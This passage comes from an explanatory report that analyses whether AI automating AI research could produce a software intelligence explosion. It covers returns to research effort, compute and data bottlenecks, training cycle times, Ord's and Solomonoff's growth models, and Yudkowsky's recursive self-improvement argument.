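When C is fixed, this is the growth equation with B = λ − β. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, twice as many researchers do twice as much work, but each further 1% gain takes 1.41 times as much work, so the growth rate rises by 41%. If β were 2 instead, each 1% gain would take four times as much work, and the growth rate would halve.

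Most of the literature states the condition in terms of r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the two examples, r is 2 and 0.5. Since B equals β × (r − 1), progress speeds up only if r is above one.

Other fields give very different values of r. If λ is 1, the estimated r is about 0.3 for the whole American economy and about 5 for computer chips. Both estimates are based on research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. If hardware is fixed and only labour grows, the relevant r would be lower.

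It is also unclear what A should measure. With better software, a developer can run the same AI system on fewer chips, and so run more AI researchers on the chips it has. It can also use the same chips to train a more capable system, which improves the researchers without adding to their number. In the second case, Chan and colleagues get the same equation only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord points out that an equation about efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", not an explosion of intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

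The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (words and word fragments) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an AI system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

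### How long a tenfold speedup would take

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and B is 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, when the software is roughly 370 times as efficient.

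The first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software improvements alone have made training more efficient. The tenfold speedup then takes about 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. In the equation, A becomes infinite roughly two months after the tenfold speedup.

The time depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped one another more than they duplicated one another's work. Ord and Tadepalli assume that λ is at most 1. In the table, only λ changes, while r and the first doubling time stay the same.

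| λ | β | B | Doublings before the pace rises tenfold | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 24 | 44 |

The starting pace matters just as much. In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency doubles every nine months, half as fast as Chan and colleagues assume. At that pace, their 17 months would become 34. But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace of progress, and the arrival of millions of AI researchers might raise it at once. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) treats that initial speedup as a separate input.

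The calculation also assumes that r stays constant. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below one, because software can't become more efficient without limit. If B instead fell steadily from 0.39 to zero over those 8.5 doublings, the pace would peak at about three times its starting level. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect such limits to bend hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve, as limits usually do in finite systems, but don't know when that would happen in AI research.

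### Estimates from past software progress

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubles every 12 months and effort doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in several fields in 2025. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) had made an earlier estimate using computer chess. Tadepalli collects these and other results.

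| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Several fields | none given | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |

Ho and Whitfill estimate a range of 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Most of the central estimates are above one, which is some evidence that feedback could sustain itself. But only the range for language models is entirely above one, and the errors in these estimates may not cancel out.

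The most worrying source of error is that computing power grew along with research effort throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when they don't. Tadepalli cites researchers who retrained older models with and without individual innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. With hardware fixed, developers could not count on many more scale-dependent gains, so r would probably be lower than the historical figures suggest.

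Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the main stage of training, and leave out later training and the tools that developers build around a finished model. They also count a more capable AI system as several ordinary researchers, which undervalues it if some problems need an exceptional researcher and can't be solved by any number of ordinary ones.

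The measure of effort is weak too. Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in a field. If progress in computer vision depends on ideas from language research, a count of vision researchers misses part of the effort. This could bias r in either direction, but only if the missing effort grew at a different rate from the counted effort.

Economists have mostly tested Jones's equation on growth of a few percent a year, so it may not hold at much faster rates. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate over an intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments to provide better evidence.

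### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

The formula L = C × A implies that enough weak AI researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If the formula were right, he argues, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, all of which contribute to the result. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on the tasks AI has already taken over. Doing a task better counts as a gain in efficiency, because Tadepalli treats higher quality and lower cost as interchangeable within a task.

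An explosion requires both the range of tasks AI can do and the cost of running it to improve fast enough. If AI can write code but people still have to choose the experiments, making code cheaper helps less and less, because research is held up by those choices. If AI learns to do nearly every task but gets no cheaper to run, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the supply of AI labour stays fixed while improvements get harder to find.

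For each of the two, Tadepalli calculates a return that has to exceed one:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. When σ is zero, extra work on one task can't make up for any shortfall on the other. The model uses values between zero and one, and the lower of the two returns determines the long-run path.

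#### Why efficiency is the likelier bottleneck

The staff of the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, so efficiency has to improve at least that fast for its returns to reach one. Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. The last column shows the logarithm of each yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of the growth factor for staff.

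| Estimate of efficiency progress | Gain per year | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Running open models, with hardware gains removed (2024–2025) | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models (2012–2023) | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale (2012–2023) | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |

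The 95% interval around the average is 0.45 to 2.52. The first estimate measures the relevant quantity, since the cost of running AI systems determines how many a developer can run, but it relies on a few open models over a short period. The fourth estimate is so low that, if it were right, efficiency alone would rule out an explosion.

Tadepalli's central estimate for capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. He starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he then estimates that each time the horizon doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

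That 60% comes from only the 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours. If he includes tasks longer than one hour, the figure falls to about 30% and the central estimate of capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much research.

The horizon trend is the larger uncertainty. Tadepalli argues that the choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate makes no difference, because both horizons grew at the same rate in METR's original data. But on the rough estimate for OpenAI's own research tasks, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the 50% horizon. Using the slower rate in Tadepalli's formula gives capability returns of about 0.6, which would make capability the bottleneck. The estimate is too crude to overturn his result, but it is a reason to doubt that capability returns are as high as 3.45.

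Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Capability returns and efficiency returns both exceeded one in 49% of them. Only capability returns did in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

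Tadepalli warns that the 49% is a share of simulations, which depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, and not the probability of an explosion. In the model, any lasting acceleration also counts as an explosion, however slow. If λ is 1 and efficiency sets the pace, returns of 1.07 correspond to a B of about 0.07, and the pace would take about 15 years to rise tenfold. Efficiency would have to double about 50 times in those years, a gain of more than a million billion times, and software would very probably reach its limits long before then. With returns barely above one, growth is therefore much closer to a steady exponential than to the 17-month case that Chan and colleagues calculate.

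In the model, people always keep some share of the tasks, so it does not cover full automation. It also omits the computing power that experiments use, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### Experiments also need chips

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to test it by training a model. If the number of researchers rises a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, most ideas may have to wait. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several possible shortages of computing power, which a developer needs to run AI researchers, carry out their experiments and train the next model.

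Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer depends on σ, which measures how easily labour can replace the computing power used for experiments. If σ is above one, more careful thought can replace experiments, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as before. If σ is below one, a fixed supply of experiments limits research even with an unlimited number of AI researchers. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

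One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing power can substitute for researchers, uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more of it per employee. The size of that response implies a σ of 2.58, which would leave an intelligence explosion possible.

But the leading models grew very quickly over the same period. If a useful experiment has to be close to the size of those models, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

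Neither estimate is strong. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This practically assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

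A good reply to the simplest version of the objection is that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given quality. Both inputs then grow together, so σ no longer matters and the condition is again that r exceeds one.

If experiments have to keep up with the leading models, more efficient training methods won't remove the compute bottleneck. They improve the experiments and the leading models by the same factor, so the experiments get no closer to the frontier. The bottleneck therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a developer can run a thousand times as many. But this is a one-time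 gain, and the bottleneck remains unless AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and say that more data would be needed to settle the question.

Even a real bottleneck could allow a large speedup before it stopped the acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case where σ is about 0.83, which makes labour and computing power weak complements. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. This ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If the two inputs start with equal weight and λ is 1, the ceiling is about 32 times today's pace when σ is 0.83, but only twice today's pace when σ is 0.5. No one has a reliable estimate of σ, so the bottleneck could either limit the size of an explosion or prevent anything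 that looks like one.

### Tasks that stay with people

Some research tasks may resist automation, such as judging which results matter or negotiating for more chips. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" in the title of a 2026 paper, which argues that they tame explosive growth. A formula in Tadepalli's model shows how strong the effect could be. If people have to do a share h of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can raise total research to at most

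(1 / h)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do without AI, where σ again refers to substitution between tasks. The table gives this ceiling for three values of σ, including Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61.

| Share of tasks only people can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

When AI can do 50% of the tasks, the limit is at least twofold because people can concentrate on the rest. When σ is above zero, plentiful work on the automated tasks also partly makes up for scarce work on the others. Tadepalli says that nobody has estimated this σ, and he takes his baseline from a model of the wider economy. Yet with 10% of tasks left to people, the limit could be tenfold or several hundredfold, depending on σ.

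If humans must still do a fixed share of tasks, acceleration therefore cannot be unlimited at any σ below one, though a very large speedup may still be possible. Sustained acceleration requires the human share to keep shrinking. In Tadepalli's model, it shrinks by the same proportion with each doubling of the time horizon, however little human work is left. This is a strong assumption, because the last few tasks could be the hardest to automate, and difficulties such as unclear goals may have little to do with how long a task takes.

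Chan and colleagues report a more general reply from Davidson and colleagues (2026), who studied a setting in which AI speeds up research on both software and hardware. They found that automating both fast enough could in principle produce an explosion, even if some tasks held back the rest. Their result gives conditions under which this would happen but no evidence that those conditions hold. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow progress.

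### Running short of data

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Hiring experts to provide examples becomes less useful once the models are better than the experts. If better software requires more data as well as more research, adding more AI systems to do research could produce improvements that developers don't have enough data to use.

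Reinforcement learning already partly gets around the shortage of data, because models learn from their own attempts at problems in mathematics and programming. Genewein and colleagues think that data AI systems generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly. AI research suits this method in one respect, since an AI researcher can change a training program, run it and measure whether the new version learns faster.

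The method works less well where results are slow, expensive or hard to judge. In biology, for example, checking a model's idea may mean waiting for a laboratory experiment. An explosion in AI research could therefore produce systems that are far better at programming and mathematics but only somewhat better at medicine.

Parts of AI research have the same difficulty. An automatic test can show that a training program runs faster, but not that a new research direction will prove important in two years. If practice on checkable tasks doesn't improve a model's judgment about research directions, there could be too little data to train that judgment, and people would still have to do the tasks that slow down the rest of the research.

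## How long each cycle of improvement takes

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out what might happen if AI systems took over the job of making computers faster. In Ord's retelling, which uses simple numbers, the AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, they then work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in half a year, and so on. Continued forever, these times add up to four years, at which point computers become infinitely fast.

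Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because new machines take time to make and install. The first four doublings happen as before and take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months, a steady sixteenfold increase each year.

| Years from the start | Speed, no minimum | Speed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
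| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |

Generation time is how long one full cycle of improvement takes, from a system to the successor it helped to make. The equations for a software intelligence explosion leave it out. In them, a better algorithm makes every AI researcher more productive as soon as one of them finds it, but in practice a developer may first have to spend months training a new model.

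Solomonoff's own model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), has no generation time either. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that this would fall to two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. The number of artificial scientists depends on how much people spend on them. The model reaches infinity after 4.6 years if a year's budget could buy the equivalent of all human computer scientists at the starting price, after 11.1 years with a tenth of that budget, and after 21.5 years with a hundredth. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mark where the equations break down, but he thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely.

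### Infinitely many cycles in a finite time

In August 2026 Ord published a theorem about growth that happens in separate cycles. Output reaches infinity by a finite date exactly when the lengths of the cycles add up to a finite total and output has no ceiling. Satisfying one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other.

Cycles can keep getting shorter and still add up to an infinite total. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec found that his model reached infinity in a finite time if computing power grew as the square of accumulated knowledge, but not if it grew in proportion to knowledge. For example, if the *n*th generation of computers is *n*² times as fast as the first, the cycles might take 1 year, then 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64 years. If it is only *n* times as fast, the cycles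 take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their total passes ten years after 12,367 cycles and keeps growing without limit.

Ord gives two examples close to this boundary. In the first, cycle *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies output by 2 raised to the power of its current level. Starting from 1, output rises to 2, 8, 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits in just over two years. Output is still finite at every date, because the cycle times add up to infinity.

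The second example meets both conditions. Cycle *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1/*n* to output. Output reaches only about 500 after a century, then becomes infinite seven months later. By then the cycles would be far too short for any physical process, but the example shows that shortening the cycles matters more than increasing what each one adds.

If the generation time has a fixed minimum, output can't become infinite in a finite time. With B at 1 and s at 1 per year, the growth equation in continuous time takes output from 10 to infinity in a tenth of a year. If the same rule applies once a year, output is 110 after one year, 12,210 after two and 149 million after three. The doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one year, so a falling doubling time doesn't show that output will soon become infinite.

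### Faster than every exponential but always finite

Growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity even in continuous time. In the growth equation, any B above zero leads to infinity, but only because the equation uses a fixed power of A. Ord considers a different rule:

dA/dt = A log A

Dividing by A shows that the growth rate is log A. It rises without limit as A grows, so A eventually overtakes any exponential. To see why A stays finite, let u = log A. The growth rate of A is also the speed at which u rises, so du/dt = u. The logarithm of A therefore grows exponentially, and A is the exponential of an exponential:

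A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

If we choose the time scale so that log A doubles once a year, an output of 10 becomes 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four. The number of zeros doubles every year but never becomes infinite.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows how narrow this class of growth is. If A grows at the rate 1 + log A, it stays finite at every date, but if that rate is squared, A reaches infinity in finite time.

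Ord thinks the rule A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total, because they learn a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil also preferred this rule, since he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But only a narrow range of such rules makes growth outpace every exponential and still stay finite, and duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could easily push growth out of that range. The range is much wider with separate cycles, because growth behaves this way whenever the gain from each cycle grows faster than output does and the generation time has a minimum.

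### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of each cycle can get arbitrarily close to zero. In the sequence he finds plausible, growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each cycle gets shorter and the growth rate rises. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, it levels off as AI approaches some limit.

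This sequence assumes that each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor. If each cycle instead adds a fixed amount, capability grows only linearly once cycles reach their minimum length. If later cycles multiply capability by larger factors, the growth rate keeps rising even after cycles stop getting shorter.

AI could stop improving at very different levels. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. AI might stop before it reasons perfectly, limited by the energy of a single star, the best possible silicon chip, or the best possible neural network. It could also run short of training data on some subjects, or stall because of flaws in the AI system that began the process. Ord therefore objects to treating the AI that an intelligence explosion produces as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

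Davidson and Houlden assume that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient after AI has automated AI research, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of recent progress. At the sixteenfold yearly growth in Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum, a millionfold gain takes five years and a gain of 10^16 takes about 13. With a one-month minimum, both would take a third as long. The range is assumed rather than measured, but it suggests that the fast exponential phase could be short even if the ceiling is very high.

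### Actual cycle times

AI developers publish few figures on how long each generation of models takes. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, puts a leading training run at about three months and the gap between frontier models at one to two years. The rest of the gap goes into research and preparation. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that training runs can take three months or more.

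Those figures are for pre-training, the long first stage that produces a base model, which post-training then turns into a useful assistant that reasons better. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tries to date pre-training by testing models on news from particular days, since their knowledge fades out where their training data end. Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards seem to share one base model, with data that end in late December 2025. If so, Anthropic released several rounds of post-training on it in less than a year, which suggests that a round takes a few months at most. The page calls its conclusions speculation, and release dates only roughly indicate how long the work took.

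| Feedback loop | Time per cycle | What could shorten it | What would stop it shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigning the tools around a finished model | seconds | faster chips and software | time to run and test the model |
| Post-training | a few months at most | faster practice and automatic marking | tasks with slow results |
| Large training run | three months or more | more chips, more efficient training | steps that must happen in order |
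| New generation of chips | about two years | AI that helps with design | manufacturing and testing |
| Building factories and data centres | years | robots | construction and deliveries |
| New method of printing chips | decades | AI research, automated laboratories | building and testing new machines |

The first and last times come from Ord. The two-year figure for chips is the historical pace of Moore's law, not the measured length of a design project. For factories, Chan and colleagues say only that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

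Hardware cycles may get longer. Epoch AI guesses that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning and operation. If current growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

Large training runs have also become longer. In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated, from 38 leading language models, that training time had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. So shorter training runs did not cause the faster AI progress of recent years. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 seem to come from separate pre-training runs, which suggests that new base models can appear less than a year apart. Developers can achieve this by overlapping runs, without shortening any of them.

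Epoch expects training runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, probably by about 2027. A developer who starts a run today is committed to today's algorithms and chips, while a rival who waits can use better ones. In the simplest model of this trade-off, the best length for a run is one divided by the combined growth rate of algorithms and hardware. Epoch estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which gives 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same formula would give about a month. Faster research would give developers a reason to shorten their runs, though they might need more chips to finish the same training in less time.

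More chips can't shorten a training run indefinitely, because training consists of many small updates to a model, each of which starts from the result of the last. Extra chips can process more data in each update, but the updates must still happen in order. Better algorithms could reduce the number of updates, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

### The cost of retraining

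Forethought estimated how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion. It assumed that, without retraining, software has to double in efficiency about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast, which makes B 0.2. With retraining, a developer also has to use one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. Progress then becomes twice as fast after about six doublings of efficiency, and B falls to 0.17.

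Retraining matters more when the feedback is strong. If one doubling were enough to double the pace without retraining, two would be needed with it, and B would fall from 1 to 0.5. By the same reasoning, if B starts at Chan and colleagues' value of 0.39, retraining lengthens the time to a tenfold speedup from 17 months to about 23.

This calculation assumes that training runs get shorter as progress speeds up. Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while a training run still lasts 100 days. In one version, software efficiency reached infinity after 16 months with retraining and after five months without it. When the first run lasted 30 days, it took ten months with retraining.

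These simulations still reach infinity because they set no minimum for the time it takes to retrain a model. Forethought and Ord agree about the early phase more than the words "infinite" and "finite" suggest, since both expect shorter cycles to speed up progress. Ord expects the cycles to stop getting shorter at some point. Forethought leaves that limit out of its model but acknowledges that some other limit would stop progress in reality.

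### Small improvements between large runs

Developers can benefit from better software before the next large training run. They can improve a model's instructions and tools, run it more cheaply, or give it more post-training, and then use the improved system in their research. Whether this shorter cycle or the cycle of large training runs sets the pace of progress depends on how much these small improvements can add without a new base model.

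Suppose a developer trains a new base model once a year, and each starts out four times as capable as the fully improved version of the one before. Small improvements can then double its capability before they run out, so capability grows eightfold a year. If AI finds these improvements in six days instead of six months, capability rises sooner after each new base model, but it still grows eightfold a year. If faster research also cuts the time between base models to six months, growth rises to 64-fold a year.

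Ord expects short cycles to run out of improvements quickly when everything else stays the same. An AI system that repeatedly redesigns its own tools may get better for a while, but the model using them doesn't change. Under his theorem, short cycles fail because their gains have a ceiling, and long cycles because they can't become arbitrarily short.

Past gains from post-training suggest that it may be able to improve models fairly far before reaching a limit. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the move to models that reason before answering. GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 on a measure of pre-training, although it came nearly three years later. This is a good reason not to treat large training runs as the only cycle that matters. But OpenAI also put far more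 computing power and new methods into post-training during those years, so its gains don't show how much post-training could achieve with fixed resources.

If a model could keep updating itself without being retrained from scratch or levelling off early, the length of large training runs would matter much less, because each generation would take as long as making and testing an update.

### What a finite record can show

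The two versions of Solomonoff's example are identical for the first 3.75 years. Three months later, one reaches infinity, while the other leads to steady exponential growth. Nobody could distinguish them by analysing only the first 3.75 years. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, data from a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity.

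Rising growth rates don't settle the question, because a growth rate can rise by the same number of percentage points every month without capability ever becoming infinite. A measured B above zero is also inconclusive. Under the rule A log A, the growth rate responds to output as if B were 0.43 near A = 10 and 0.05 near A = 100 million. Someone who measured 0.43 and assumed it was constant would wrongly predict that capability becomes infinite.

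Growth can look steady shortly before it accelerates sharply. In Moravec's 1999 model, people keep improving computers at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more to the work. When computers contribute a tenth as much as people, progress is only 10% faster than with people alone. If computing power doubles every two years with human effort alone, the model reaches infinite computing power less than seven years after that point. Ceilings are also hard to see in advance. In ordinary S-shaped growth, the growth rate is still 94% of its initial value when output is a sixteenth of the ceiling, only four doublings below it.

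A recent example from OpenAI shows how hard this is with real data. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. On these lines, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

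Either smoothly accelerating growth or a single change of strategy could produce such a bend. OpenAI's pre-training had barely improved for most of the earlier period, so part of the bend may come from the company returning to a stage of training it had neglected. According to Mowshowitz, Ord also suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI took the test text from its own code and acknowledges that there is little of it, and later models divide text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern. Even if the speedup is real, there is less than a year of data after the bend, which is too little to tell whether the new rate will hold, rise again or fall.

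Ord suggests requiring developers to report how long each cycle of improvement takes, especially for pre-training and for post-training with reinforcement learning. As with a capability curve, past data wouldn't settle what happens next, since the fifth cycle could be any length after cycles of 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. But the reports would distinguish shorter cycles from larger gains per cycle, which a single capability curve combines. Engineers could also examine what takes up the three months of the latest cycle, and whether any of it can go faster.

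## What the cases share, and what carries over to AI

The table compares the eight cases, which differ in more than cycle time. The entries for the last case are forecasts, because AI systems can't yet do all the work of AI research.

| Case | Measure of output | B | What the search used | Did output return as input? | Time per cycle | What ended any acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in flasks | Relative fitness | −8 to −10.5 | A fixed daily ration of glucose | Hardly | A few hours | There was none |
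| Marine animals | Number of genera | Disputed, even in sign | Food and living space | Perhaps, if species create openings for others | One animal generation | Unclear whether there was any |
| Hominin brains | Brain volume | Very roughly 2.5 | Births, and food for larger brains | Perhaps, through culture | One human generation | Unknown, but brains have shrunk since the late Stone Age |
| World population | Number of people | About 1 until the 1960s | People and land | Yes, through inventions | One human generation | Smaller families as incomes rose |
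| World output | Gross world product | 0.55 (Roodman), or 0 within each mode (Hanson) | People, capital and energy | Yes | None measured | Smaller families and the end of catch-up growth |
| Industrial research | American productivity | About −1 since 1950 | 23 times as many researchers as in the 1930s | Weakly | About two years for chips | No lasting acceleration since 1950 |
| AI progress since 2024 | Time horizon | About 0 | Fast-growing spending on chips and staff | Partly, and increasingly | Months to two years | One step up in 2024, then a steady rate |
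| AI doing all AI research | Software efficiency | 0.07 or 0.39 in two forecasts | A fixed stock of chips | Yes, by assumption | Three months or more for a large training run | Probably limits on software, experiments or cycle time |

The figure for brains is rough. Brains grew by an average of 6% per million years when they were around 400 ml, and 40% when they were around 820 ml. Growth became 6.4 times as fast while volume slightly more than doubled, which gives a B of about 2.5.

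We can't rank values of B measured on different scales, because B depends on the scale. Brain growth has the highest B in the table, which would make it the most explosive process there, although brains took three million years to triple. If some mental ability rises with the fifth power of brain volume, the same fossils give that ability a B of only 0.5.

B was clearly positive where output went back into the search, as in world population and world output, and negative where little of it did, as in the flasks and industrial research. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because economists derived most of the early output figures from population figures, which makes those two rows nearly the same case, and because the feedback between brains and culture is a conjecture.

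### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known argument that past growth is a poor guide to AI comes from Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, written in 2008 during a long exchange with Hanson. It first distinguishes a search from its products. Natural selection is a search that works through mutation, reproduction and selection, and cats and butterflies are among its products. Its products almost never change how it works, though Yudkowsky counts cells, DNA and sex as rare exceptions.

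In his account, human invention has the same structure. Science and writing help people think, but people still think with the brain the first farmers had. Discovering Bayes's theorem, the mathematical rule for updating beliefs on evidence, did not make the discoverer's brain follow it.

Yudkowsky concludes that evolution and human brains each applied a roughly constant pressure for long periods. Their products still accumulated at an accelerating pace, because one innovation makes others possible. But an AI that could redesign itself would improve its own search process, so its output would determine how much pressure it applied next. Even if a given amount of effort produced the same improvement as before, progress over time would look completely different. Extending a graph of past output against time is therefore the wrong way to predict such an AI's progress.

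His example of a small change to the brain is new drugs that each add five IQ points. He could believe that such drugs would cut the economy's doubling time to about seven years, but he saw no reason why a fully self-improving AI should fit the same pattern of economic growth.

Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to reinvesting interest. A bond that pays $10 a year pays $30 over three years if the owner spends the interest, but the returns compound if the owner uses it to buy more bonds. In symbols, y = f(t) becomes dy/dt = f(y). Yudkowsky used this equation to explain why past trends may not continue once there is a feedback loop, though he didn't think anyone could describe a real AI by solving such an equation.

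The loop doesn't guarantee fast progress. A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, can optimise itself once and perhaps run 50% faster, but then it has nothing left to improve. EURISKO, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stalled. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to stall like this or to accelerate explosively, because anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

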